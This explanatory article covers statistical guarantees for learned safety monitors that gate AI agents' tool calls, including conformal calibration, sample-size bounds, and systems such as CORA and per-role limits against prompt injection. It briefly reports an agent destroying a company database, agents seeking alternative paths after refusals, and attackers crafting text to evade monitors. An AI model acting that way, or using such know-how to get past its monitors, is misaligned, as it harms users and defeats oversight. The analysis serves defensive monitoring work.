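# What statistical guarantees learned safety monitors can give when used as hard gates

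## What is a learned safety monitor, and what does it mean to use one as a hard gate?

A learned safety monitor is a machine-learning model that scores how dangerous an AI agent's proposed action is. Developers build them because agents now work on real accounts and files, and because much of what people want an agent to avoid, such as revealing a secret or doing more than a vague instruction allows, is hard to write as an exact rule. A monitor is a hard gate when its output alone determines whether the action runs.

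Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. Consumers can already buy agents. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, assistants that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, for a subscription of $20 a month.

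To send an email, the language model inside an agent must write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. An ordinary program around the model then carries out the request. A gate acts after the model writes the request and before the program carries it out.

### An assistant with three policies

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of runtime safety for agents, uses an example that is small enough to keep in mind throughout. An assistant acts for one user through two tools. One sends an email, given a recipient and a body; the other transfers money, given a recipient and an amount. The assistant must obey three policies:

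- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in one day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Code can check the daily cap. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a plumber $420 today. Another $100 transfer would bring the total to $520, so the program refuses it. This check needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot tamper with. The revocation policy needs only a stored record of whether access still stands. Both are deterministic rules, which are policy checks that code can decide exactly.

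Half of the personal-data policy is just as easy to check, because a program can look up the recipient on a list. The other half depends on whether the body contains personal data, which can't be determined by a lookup. A program can spot a string of digits shaped like a card number, but it will have much more trouble with "the tenant upstairs has started dialysis", which discloses one person's medical condition without a name or number. A person or a model has to read the sentence and judge it, and may judge it wrongly. So only this policy needs a classifier.

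### One email through the gate

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a summary of the month's orders to a new accountant. The assistant opens a spreadsheet, drafts an email that includes customers' names and home addresses, and writes a call to the email tool. The program around the model holds the call and checks the accountant's email address against the approved list. The address isn't on the list, so the program passes the case to the monitor.

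The monitor reads the proposed action *a* along with the history *h* that led up to it and returns a score *s*(*h*, *a*) on a scale from 0 to 1, here 0.83. The operator has set the threshold *θ* at 0.60. The gate blocks any action for which *s*(*h*, *a*) ≥ *θ*, so this email is not sent. The assistant receives a refusal, redrafts the summary with order totals only, and proposes a second email, which scores 0.12 and is sent.

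*StepGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to inspect each tool call before it runs, while the monitor in *OSGuard* (2026) is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. The OSGuard monitor receives the user's original request, the current state of the screen and the candidate action. It outputs a label (allowed, unrelated or unsafe), so an operator has no threshold to adjust. Choosing a threshold from data requires a monitor that outputs a number. That number need not be a probability, so a score of 0.83 does not have to mean an 83% chance of harm, as long as more dangerous actions tend to score higher.

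Monitors also differ in the feedback they give the agent after a block. The agent does not see the reasoning of StepGuard's monitor, while OSGuard's monitor returns a short explanation to help the agent revise. Either way, the agent usually tries again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal.

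### Why a gate and not an alarm

The same monitor's scores could trigger an alarm instead of controlling a gate. Computer security has long had names for these two arrangements. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes an intrusion detection system as one that watches events on a network and flags possible incidents. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop them.

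If the monitor gives a leaking email a low score, neither an alarm nor a gate will stop it. The two differ when the score is high. A gate blocks the action, while an alarm lets it run and notifies a person, who reads the alert minutes or hours later. That is often good enough for a file edit, because the person can restore the old copy from version control. But nobody can recall an email from a stranger's inbox, and a transfer may be just as final. Agents also work faster than people read. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds.

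Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A later review would have come too late for those calls. The estimate relies on classifications by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

Asking the user to approve every action before it runs combines the timing of a gate with a person's judgement. Many coding agents do this by default, but it depends on users paying attention to the prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of what an agent proposes is presumably fine. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up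 reviewing prompts because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and filesystems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both deployed monitors that take over much of this approval work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version and warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". (Neither is a perfectly hard gate. Anthropic's, for instance, calls a person back in after three refusals in a row.)

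If a monitor only raises an alarm, its operator can set the threshold low and have a person dismiss the false alarms. With a hard gate, no one reviews the monitor's decisions, so a wrongly blocked email stays blocked and a wrongly allowed one is sent and can't be recalled. The threshold sets the balance between these two errors.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate makes two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows. The false-block rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks. Much of the literature calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 emails to recipients not on the approved list. Of these emails, 50 contain personal data.

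| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous emails | 45 | 5 (misses) | 50 |
| Safe emails | 19 (false blocks) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The gate missed 5 of the 50 dangerous emails, a miss rate of 10%, and blocked 19 of the 950 safe ones, a false-block rate of 2%. The denominator for each rate is the total of its own row. Dividing the 5 missed leaks by all 1,000 emails would give 0.5%, a figure that is low mostly because leaks were rare. If the same gate received 500 dangerous emails, it would let about 50 through.

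Of the 64 emails in the blocked column, 19 were safe, or about 30%, even though the false-block rate is only 2%. Safe emails outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, so a small fraction of them makes up a large part of what the gate blocks.

An operator's ordinary logs contain only the bottom row of this table. They record that the gate blocked 64 emails and allowed 936, but they don't distinguish the 5 misses from the 931 allowed emails that were fine. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for agents in production, states that block and allow rates are not estimates of error rates, and that finding the error rates requires examples with known labels.

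The mistakes are often understandable. StepGuard reports a manual review of 575 of its monitor's errors, of which 307 were false blocks and 268 were misses. In 79 of the false blocks, the surroundings looked suspicious but the agent had handled them safely. In 47 of the misses, the monitor misjudged what a tool does or how someone could misuse it.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The lowest setting, block-all, stops every action. It has a miss rate of zero, so it satisfies any guarantee about misses, but it makes the assistant useless. A guarantee about the miss rate therefore means little unless we also know the false-block rate.

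### The calibration set, and the assumption it needs

To choose a threshold sensibly, an operator needs a calibration set, which consists of examples with known labels that were not used to train the monitor. Fresh examples matter because a model may do much better on its training examples than on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, work through a case with about 500 held-out examples and describe them as giving an honest appraisal of the model's performance.

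Suppose the operator collects 200 emails that people have labelled as leaks, scores them, and finds a threshold that catches 190. That result describes only those 200 emails. The operator cares about the next leak, which nobody has seen yet, and needs some basis for extending the result to it.

The usual assumption connecting the new leak to the 200 old ones is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, random quantities *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For the gate, this means that the new leak's score is no more likely than any old leak's score to rank first, last or anywhere in between.

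Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. Suppose the gate checks two emails, and we write 1 for each one it blocks and 0 for each one it allows. Suppose also that the outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two emails changes none of these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable. But the outcomes are not independent, because the chance that the gate blocks the second email drops from 1/2 to 1/4 once it has blocked the first.

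For guarantees about missed dangerous actions, Ray needs exchangeability only among dangerous actions. The dangerous examples in the calibration set must resemble the dangerous actions that the agent later proposes, but the proportion of safe to dangerous actions can change. The calibration set alone cannot confirm this assumption. It fails if the operator collected the emails in January and the assistant starts serving a hospital in June, or if an outsider who has studied the gate starts writing text to get past it.

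### Four kinds of promise

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Four of them matter for a gate. Here they are from weakest to strongest, with a target miss rate of 5% wherever a rate comes in:

1. True on average: if operators repeated the whole exercise many times, drawing a new calibration set, setting a threshold and then meeting a new dangerous email, the gate would allow that email at most 5% of the time.
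2. True with high confidence: unless the operator had bad luck with the calibration set, which happens at most (say) one time in twenty, the gate's true miss rate is 5% or less.
3. True for every alteration of an input within a limit: nobody can change the gate's verdict on this email by altering it by no more than a stated amount.
4. True for every sequence of actions: whatever the agent proposes, and in whatever order, the forbidden event never happens.

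Statisticians call the average kind a marginal guarantee. Suppose a hundred companies install the same monitor, each with its own calibration set, so that each gets a slightly different threshold and therefore a different true miss rate. A marginal guarantee limits only the average miss rate across companies. Some could have a rate of 9% as long as others had 2%, and no company would know which group it was in. Under a high-confidence guarantee, about 95 or more of the hundred would have a true miss rate of 5% or less.

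Both still average over emails, so they can hide consistent failure on a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into groups of 90% and 10%. A method that is right for everyone in the larger group and wrong for everyone in the smaller one is still right 90% of the time. Similarly, if 5% of leaks were written in Welsh and the rest in English, a gate with a true miss rate of 5% could miss every Welsh leak and catch all the others.

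A proof that a monitor's verdict will stay the same under any change to the input within a set limit is usually called a robustness certificate. It is stronger than a guarantee that averages over changes in that it covers even the worst change within the limit, however unlikely. The verdict itself can still be wrong. If the monitor wrongly passes an email about a tenant's dialysis, a certificate for that verdict proves only that small edits would not change it.

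The guarantee about every sequence must hold with certainty, however the agent behaves. A program can meet it for the daily cap by adding up the transfers and comparing the total with the limit each time, provided that the clock and the running totals are correct. For the personal-data policy, it would require a monitor that never misses a leak.

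## How does conformal calibration set a threshold that limits missed dangerous actions?

To set a gate's threshold by conformal calibration, the operator runs the monitor on actions that people have labelled as dangerous, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold low enough that the next dangerous action will score above it with at least a specified probability. The method works with any monitor, however badly trained, and assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

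### Split conformal prediction

The method began as a way to attach honest uncertainty to a model's predictions. Suppose an image classifier has to name the animal in a photo. Split conformal prediction replaces its single best guess with a set of labels that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. ("Split" refers to keeping the calibration examples apart from the training examples.) Angelopoulos and Bates give the recipe:

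1. Hold back some labelled photos, perhaps 500, as the calibration set.
2. Give each photo an error score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the *n* error scores and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the error rate the user will accept. With 500 photos and *α* = 10%, this is the 451st smallest.
4. For a new photo, return every label whose error score would be no larger than that cut-off.

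The set contains the true label with probability at least 90% and, if no scores tie, at most 90.2%. This holds even for a terrible model. If the scores are random noise, the sets still contain the true label 90% of the time, but only because they contain most of the possible labels.

A gate has only two verdicts, so it can use a simpler form of the ranking idea. Suppose the monitor has scored seven leaking emails at 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.67, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.93, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.44, so that the gate blocks any email with that score or higher. The gate misses only the leak that scored 0.31. If an eighth leak is exchangeable with these seven, it is equally likely to take any of the eight places in the ranking. The gate misses it if it scores below 0.44, which means it ranks lowest or second lowest. The chance of that is 2/8, or 25%, which is higher than the miss rate of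 1/7, or about 14%, on the calibration leaks.

The same argument works for any number of examples. If the gate misses *k* of *n* dangerous calibration actions, its chance of missing the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), as long as no scores tie. A threshold therefore qualifies for a target *α* if

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The operator picks the highest threshold that qualifies, since a higher threshold blocks less safe work. Here is what the rule permits at a target of 5%:

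| Dangerous calibration examples | Misses permitted | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | no threshold qualifies except block-all | 1/19 = 5.3% even with no misses |
| 19 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 99 | 4 | 5/100 = 5% |
| 200 | 9 | 10/201 = 4.98% |

The operator in the previous section had 200 labelled leaks and a threshold that caught 190 of them. The miss rate on those leaks is 10/200, or 5%, but the conformal rule adds one to both numbers, which gives 11/201, or about 5.5%. To meet a 5% limit, the operator has to lower the threshold until the gate catches one more leak.

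With 18 or fewer examples of leaks, the operator has to block everything to guarantee a 5% target, however good the monitor is. This holds even if the monitor scores every leak at 0.99 and every safe email at 0.01, because with 18 examples a new leak can have a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5.3%, of scoring lower than all the old ones. A 1% target needs at least 99 dangerous examples, and a 0.1% target needs 999. These requirements are not specific to AI. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that thresholds based on ranked scores, along with minimum sample sizes, go back to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one kind of error while minimizing the other.

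### Conformal risk control

The rule so far treats every miss as equally bad, but an operator may care more about an email that exposes 400 customers than about one that exposes a single customer. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to losses that vary with the severity of a miss. The operator could give each missed leak a loss between 0 and 1 based on the share of the customer database it exposes.

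Let *λ* be the strictness of the gate, so that *λ* = 1 − *θ* and a larger *λ* blocks more. Let *L*ᵢ(*λ*) be the loss on calibration action *i* at that strictness, and let *B* be the largest loss possible. The method chooses *λ̂*, the smallest *λ* for which

(*L*₁(*λ*) + … + *L*ₙ(*λ*) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

If no *λ* satisfies this, *λ̂* is the strictest setting, which for a gate means blocking every action. With *λ̂* chosen this way, the theorem guarantees that the expected loss on the next action is at most *α*. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block, the losses add up to *k* and *B* equals 1, so the condition reduces to the (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) rule.

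Besides exchangeability, the main condition is that the loss is monotone, meaning it never rises as the gate gets stricter. A loss that counts missed dangerous actions is monotone because lowering the threshold can turn a miss into a block but never the reverse. The strictest setting must also have a loss of at most *α*, which blocking every action satisfies because its loss is zero.

The proof is short. It uses a second, imaginary setting that nobody could compute in practice.

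1. Pretend that the operator can already see the new action. Put it in a pool with the *n* calibration actions, and let *λ′* be the smallest strictness at which the average loss over the whole pool is at most *α*.
2. The real setting *λ̂* is at least as strict as *λ′*. The real rule charges the unseen action the maximum loss *B*, and its actual loss cannot be higher. So any strictness that passes the real rule also keeps the pool's average within *α*. If nothing passes the real rule, the gate blocks everything, and no setting is stricter than that.
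3. Since the loss is monotone, the new action's loss at *λ̂* is no greater than its loss at *λ′*.
4. The value of *λ′* depends on which actions are in the pool and not on their order. By exchangeability, the new action is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its expected loss at *λ′* is the pool's average loss. That average is at most *α*, because this is how we chose *λ′*.

The proof needs *λ′* because the averaging argument cannot apply to *λ̂* directly. That argument treats the new action the same way as the *n* old ones, but the operator computes *λ̂* from the old actions alone.

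For independent examples with no ties, the expected miss rate is within 1/(*n* + 1) of the target, so the threshold is only slightly stricter than necessary when *n* is large. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to calibrate a model to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%.

Some quantities that an operator might want to limit, such as the share of sent emails that are leaks, are not monotone. In the earlier table of 1,000 emails, the gate allowed 936, of which 5 were leaks, or 0.53%. If a stricter threshold stopped 400 more safe emails but no more leaks, the share would rise to 5 out of 536, or 0.93%. With the 2022 rule, losses like this can exceed the target by almost any amount.

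*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a replacement guarantee that adds a correction to the target. The correction depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed from the data. It should be small for a monitor that ranks actions well, and an operator can estimate it by resampling the calibration set.

### What an average leaves open

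A conformal limit on misses is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds on average over calibration sets, but the operator has only one calibration set. In the polyp test, the miss rate averaged just under the 10% target with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the individual splits must have exceeded the target.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true error rate across calibration sets, which lets us calculate how often a gate's true miss rate exceeds its target. With 99 independent leaks, 4 misses and no ties, it is a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If a hundred operators each calibrated a gate this way, about 44 would have a true miss rate above 5%, and nine or ten would have one above 8%. With 999 leaks and 49 misses, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, so the overshoots are smaller,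 but nearly half of the operators would still exceed the target. An operator who wants to be confident about one gate needs a high-confidence bound, which requires more examples for the same target.

The 5% is the chance that the gate allows an email if that email is a leak. A user looking at a sent email wants a different number, the chance that the email is a leak given that the gate allowed it, which depends on how common leaks are.

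A limit that held separately for every possible email would be far more useful, but Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, concludes that an exact guarantee for each input is usually not achievable. Almost every email is unique, so the operator has no identical ones to calibrate on. The paper distinguishes this kind of guarantee from those that hold given the calibration set or given the true label. A guarantee for each label is possible if the method calibrates on that label alone, which the gate's rule does by counting only dangerous actions.

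Conformal calibration can also limit the miss rate within subgroups, such as languages. In the earlier example, a gate with a 5% miss rate missed every leak in Welsh. Calibrating a separate threshold for each language would fix this, but each threshold needs its own dangerous examples. An operator with 400 examples of English leaks and 6 of Welsh ones would have to block every Welsh email to keep a 5% limit in both languages.

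The gate must also be able to identify whether an email belongs to the group before it decides. This is usually easy for emails in Welsh but hard for "leaks that disclose an illness by implication", because recognising those leaks is the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

### Misses among dangerous actions, or harm among all actions

A 5% limit could apply to the dangerous actions alone, as a limit on the miss rate does, or to everything the agent does. In the latter case it caps the share of all actions that are both dangerous and allowed, which was 0.5% in the earlier table of emails. Call this share the harm rate. A simple formula connects it to the miss rate:

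harm rate = share of actions that are dangerous × miss rate.

Here are the harm rates of two gates, one of which allows everything:

| | 1% of actions are dangerous | 40% of actions are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that allows everything (miss rate 100%) | 1% | 40% |
| Gate with a miss rate of 5% | 0.05% | 2% |

When dangerous actions are rare, a gate that blocks nothing meets a 5% limit on the harm rate. Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 actions from ordinary use, 10 of them dangerous. Allowing all of them gives (10 + 1)/1,001, or about 1.1%, well inside the limit. Conformal calibration picks the least strict threshold that meets the limit, so it would pick one that allows every action, and the guarantee would still be valid.

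The harm rate also changes with the mix of actions. If attackers start sending the agent malicious documents and dangerous actions rise from 1% to 40% of all actions, the harm rate of either gate grows fortyfold, even if the monitor is as good at spotting each dangerous action as before. The miss rate does not change as long as exchangeability among dangerous actions still holds.

The harm rate is closer to the number of accidents an operator will have to deal with, and every logged action counts towards *n*, so the minimum sample size is easy to reach. For a safety gate, though, the miss rate seems the better target, because an operator can't meet it by relying on dangerous actions staying rare. Using the miss rate does require finding enough examples of dangerous actions.

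### Harm per step on a phone

Published systems differ in which of these rates they limit. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a conformal gate for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The system executes actions with low scores and passes the rest to a second model, the Diagnostician, which can abort, ask the user to confirm, or send the agent back to reconsider.

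CORA assigns a loss of 1 to a step that is harmful and that the system executes. The guarantee limits the average loss over all steps, which is the harm rate. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% setting as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. That percentage differs slightly from the harm rate because its denominator leaves out the steps that the system held back. It is also non-monotone, so the 2022 theorem doesn't cover it. The two rates are close when the system executes most steps. Their proof sketch also applies the averaging argument directly to the calibrated threshold, skipping the imaginary threshold, but the theorem they rely on is sound.

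On a pool of 1,075 steps with a target of 5%, calibration set a threshold of 0.952. The system then executed 89.95% of the steps, and 26 steps (2.42% of the pool) were both harmful and executed, which is within the target. The gate's miss rate also depends on how many harmful steps the pool contained, since 26 misses would be about 87% of 30 harmful steps but only 9% of 300.

When a separate experiment on the same threshold included the Diagnostician's decisions, the share of executed steps rose to 93.30% and the harm rate rose to 5.67%, above the target. Presumably the Diagnostician let through some steps that the Guardian had blocked. The conformal guarantee covers the threshold, and it no longer holds if a later component can overturn a block.

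A limit on the harm rate may be easy to meet, as CORA's main benchmark shows. It contains 150 tasks across 29 apps, which people wrote to involve harm. Four agents with no gate had harm rates of 0.40%, 0.84%, 3.58% and 5.73%, compared with 4.37% for CORA, so three of the four would have met a 5% limit without a gate. Feng and colleagues attribute the lowest rate to an agent that often refused or stopped early.

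The CORA paper's test on MobileRisk, a public benchmark for phone agents, gives better evidence of the error rates for dangerous and safe cases separately. CORA caught 76% of the dangerous cases, missed about 24%, and flagged 54% of the safe ones.

Other designs pass uncertain cases to a more cautious model or a person. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates the threshold at which the main model must do this. It computes its loss from the cautious model's scores, so the guarantee is relative to those scores and doesn't cover dangers the cautious model fails to detect.

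### A separate limit for rare arguments

Some arguments of a tool call are more sensitive than others. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should almost never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) assigns each argument a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. It counts a violation when outside text has changed an argument against the user's intent and the gate allows it.

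If the operator sets one limit for all arguments together, the harmless ones can hide a high violation rate among the dangerous ones. This is the same problem as in the Welsh example, but the errors here are more serious. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in the data, so a 1% limit overall could hide a violation rate of 1%/0.12, or roughly 8%, among targets if all the violations happened there.

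This dilution occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. A gate with a single 10% limit let through every attacked target, yet its overall violation rate was only 2.9%.

The remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each role, giving each its own threshold and limit. Depending on the model behind the agent, the calibration sets contained 145 to 531 targets, enough for a 1% limit. Across six models, Rahman and colleagues measured violation rates of 0.0% to 0.3% among targets.

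No calibration set contained more than 22 credentials, but a 1% limit requires at least 99. The paper pools credentials with targets and commands to reach that minimum, and acknowledges that the resulting guarantee covers only the pool as a whole. The miss rate for credentials could in principle exceed 1% within the pool, for the same reason that the miss rate for targets could exceed 1% within the whole call.

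These limits still apply to the violation rate over all arguments of a role, including the ones nobody attacked. This hardly matters in the benchmarks, where attackers went after 85% to 94% of the targets, but it could matter a great deal in ordinary use. If attackers reach one recipient field in a thousand, a gate that lets every attack through has a violation rate of 0.1% and meets a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked arguments, so its limit doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

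The protection reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In replays of recorded runs, agents completed 35.1% of their tasks without any defence, 9.9% when the per-role gate rejected suspicious calls outright, and 25.2% when the gate replaced a suspicious value with a trusted one instead of stopping the call. The gate interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments, largely because the underlying detector was mediocre, and calibration can make a weak detector meet a limit on missed dangerous actions only by blocking more.

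### Limiting false blocks instead

An operator can also turn the method around and calibrate on safe examples. The result is a limit on false blocks, with no limit on misses. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this for email screening. They score 2,000 legitimate emails and then ask, for each new email, how many of those scored at least as high. If *m* of them did, the new email gets the value

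*p* = (*m* + 1)/(2,000 + 1).

At a 1% target, the system flags an email when *p* is at most 0.01, which means no more than 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails looked at least as suspicious. On average, it will flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. Smaller values of *p* trigger stronger responses, from analyst review up to automatic blocking at 0.005 or below.

Bista and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on a validation set. They tested three monitors on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. The monitors were BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, older general-purpose models they only prompted for a probability.

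| Monitor | False flags, usual threshold | False flags, conformal | Miss rate, usual threshold | Miss rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

All three monitors met the 1% target on false flags, and the guarantee was valid for each of them, including the one that Bista and colleagues say they would reject for use. The miss rates depended on the monitor's quality, and GPT-4o's was 43.6%.

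Coarse scores caused many of the misses. GPT-4o returned 10 distinct values and Claude 11, while BERT returned 1,176. When hundreds of emails share the same score, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so it can't get close to the target. Averaging three GPT-4o runs gave 105 distinct values and lowered the miss rate to 26.8%, with false flags still at only 0.5%. A gate that limits misses would have the same problem, but coarse scores would make it block more safe actions.

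Calibrating on safe examples limits how often the monitor flags safe actions, but not how often it misses dangerous ones. Its advantages are that safe examples are plentiful and that the guarantee is harder for an outsider to break. For example, disguising a phishing email doesn't change how legitimate emails score, so the limit on false flags still holds unless the attacker can tamper with the calibration set or with legitimate mail. The disguised email does get through more often, however.

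## How many dangerous examples does a high-confidence bound need?

An operator who wants 95% confidence that a gate misses at most 5% of dangerous actions needs at least 59 independent examples of such actions, and the gate has to catch every one. A 1% limit requires 299 examples, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million.

These figures are higher than the minimums for conformal calibration because the promise is stronger. Conformal calibration limits only the average miss rate, which many individual gates can exceed. A high-confidence guarantee has two parameters, a limit *α* on the true miss rate and a probability *δ* of drawing an unlucky calibration set:

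P(true miss rate ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Computer scientists call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to *δ* and "approximately" to *α*. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s.

### When the gate catches every example

Suppose the operator fixes the threshold and then tests the gate on *n* fresh leaks. A gate with a true miss rate of *α* catches each leak with probability 1 − *α*, and all *n* with probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 leaks, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A higher miss rate makes a perfect result even less likely, so if the operator accepts a gate only when it catches all 59 leaks, a gate that misses more than 5% will pass less than one time in twenty.

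In general, a perfect run is enough when (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*, which means

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*).

At 95% confidence this comes to roughly 3/*α*, about three times the conformal minimum:

| Limit on the miss rate | Minimum for conformal calibration | Minimum at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

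Tightening the limit requires many more dangerous examples than raising the confidence level. For a 5% limit, the minimum is 59 examples at 95% confidence, 90 at 99%, and 135 at 99.9%. But for a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, an operator who labels 20 new leaks a day would need about 400 years to collect enough.

The 95% confidence applies to the testing procedure, not to any particular gate that passes. If an operator tests only bad gates, every gate that passes will be bad, although the procedure guarantees that few will pass.

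The examples must also be independent, which is a stronger requirement than exchangeability. Suppose a gate catches 70% of the kinds of leak that exist, however they are worded, and misses the other 30%. If it is tested on 59 rewordings of one randomly chosen leak, it has a 70% chance of catching all 59, despite its 30% miss rate. The 59 emails are exchangeable because their order carries no information, but together they provide about as much evidence as one example. Several actions from a single task can be dependent in the same way.

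Counting only independent examples can leave very few. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor for web agents that ranked cases fairly well but had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Those cases were used to limit false alarms, which takes the same arithmetic as limiting missed dangerous cases. A 10% limit at 95% confidence needs 29 cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

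### When the gate misses some

Requiring zero misses can reject a good gate. A gate with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 leaks. With more examples, the operator can allow a few misses and still prove the same limit.

The exact method for this dates from 1934 and is named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. If the gate misses *k* of *n* independent leaks, the upper bound on its miss rate is the value *q* for which a gate with miss rate *q* would miss *k* or fewer with probability exactly *δ*:

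P(Binomial(*n*, *q*) ≤ *k*) = *δ*.

If the true miss rate were above *q*, the probability of a result this good would be less than *δ*. When there are no misses (*k* = 0), the formula reduces to (1 − *q*)ⁿ = *δ*. The table gives the smallest number of examples needed at 95% confidence.

| Misses | Examples for a 5% limit | Examples for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
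| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

With 208 examples and up to 5 misses permitted, the gate with a true miss rate of 1% passes about 98% of the time.

The operator in the earlier example had 200 leaks and a threshold that caught 190. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate for 10 misses in 200 is about 8.3%, well above a 5% limit. Conformal calibration would allow 9 misses in 200 for a 5% target, but a high-confidence bound allows only 4. The operator has to lower the threshold until the gate catches 196 leaks, which will also block more safe emails.

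Cruder formulas need more examples to give the same bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for averages, bounds the miss rate at the observed rate plus √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)). Even with no misses, it needs 600 examples to reach a 5% bound, ten times as many as the exact method. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound when each loss is 0 or 1, as it is for a miss. For losses that vary with severity, they recommend a bound that accounts for their variance.

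### Testing many candidates on the same data

All of this assumes that the operator chose one gate before looking at the data. Suppose instead that the operator writes 20 prompts for a language-model monitor and tests each on the same 59 leaks, and that every prompt has a true miss rate just above 5%. Each prompt has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one prompt catches them all is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%. The operator will choose that prompt and believe its miss rate is below 5%.

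Choosing a threshold by its observed error rate is also a search over many candidates, and it often fails even with plenty of data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with an average of half the points coming from the class where errors mattered most. For each dataset, they chose the least strict threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5% on that class. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

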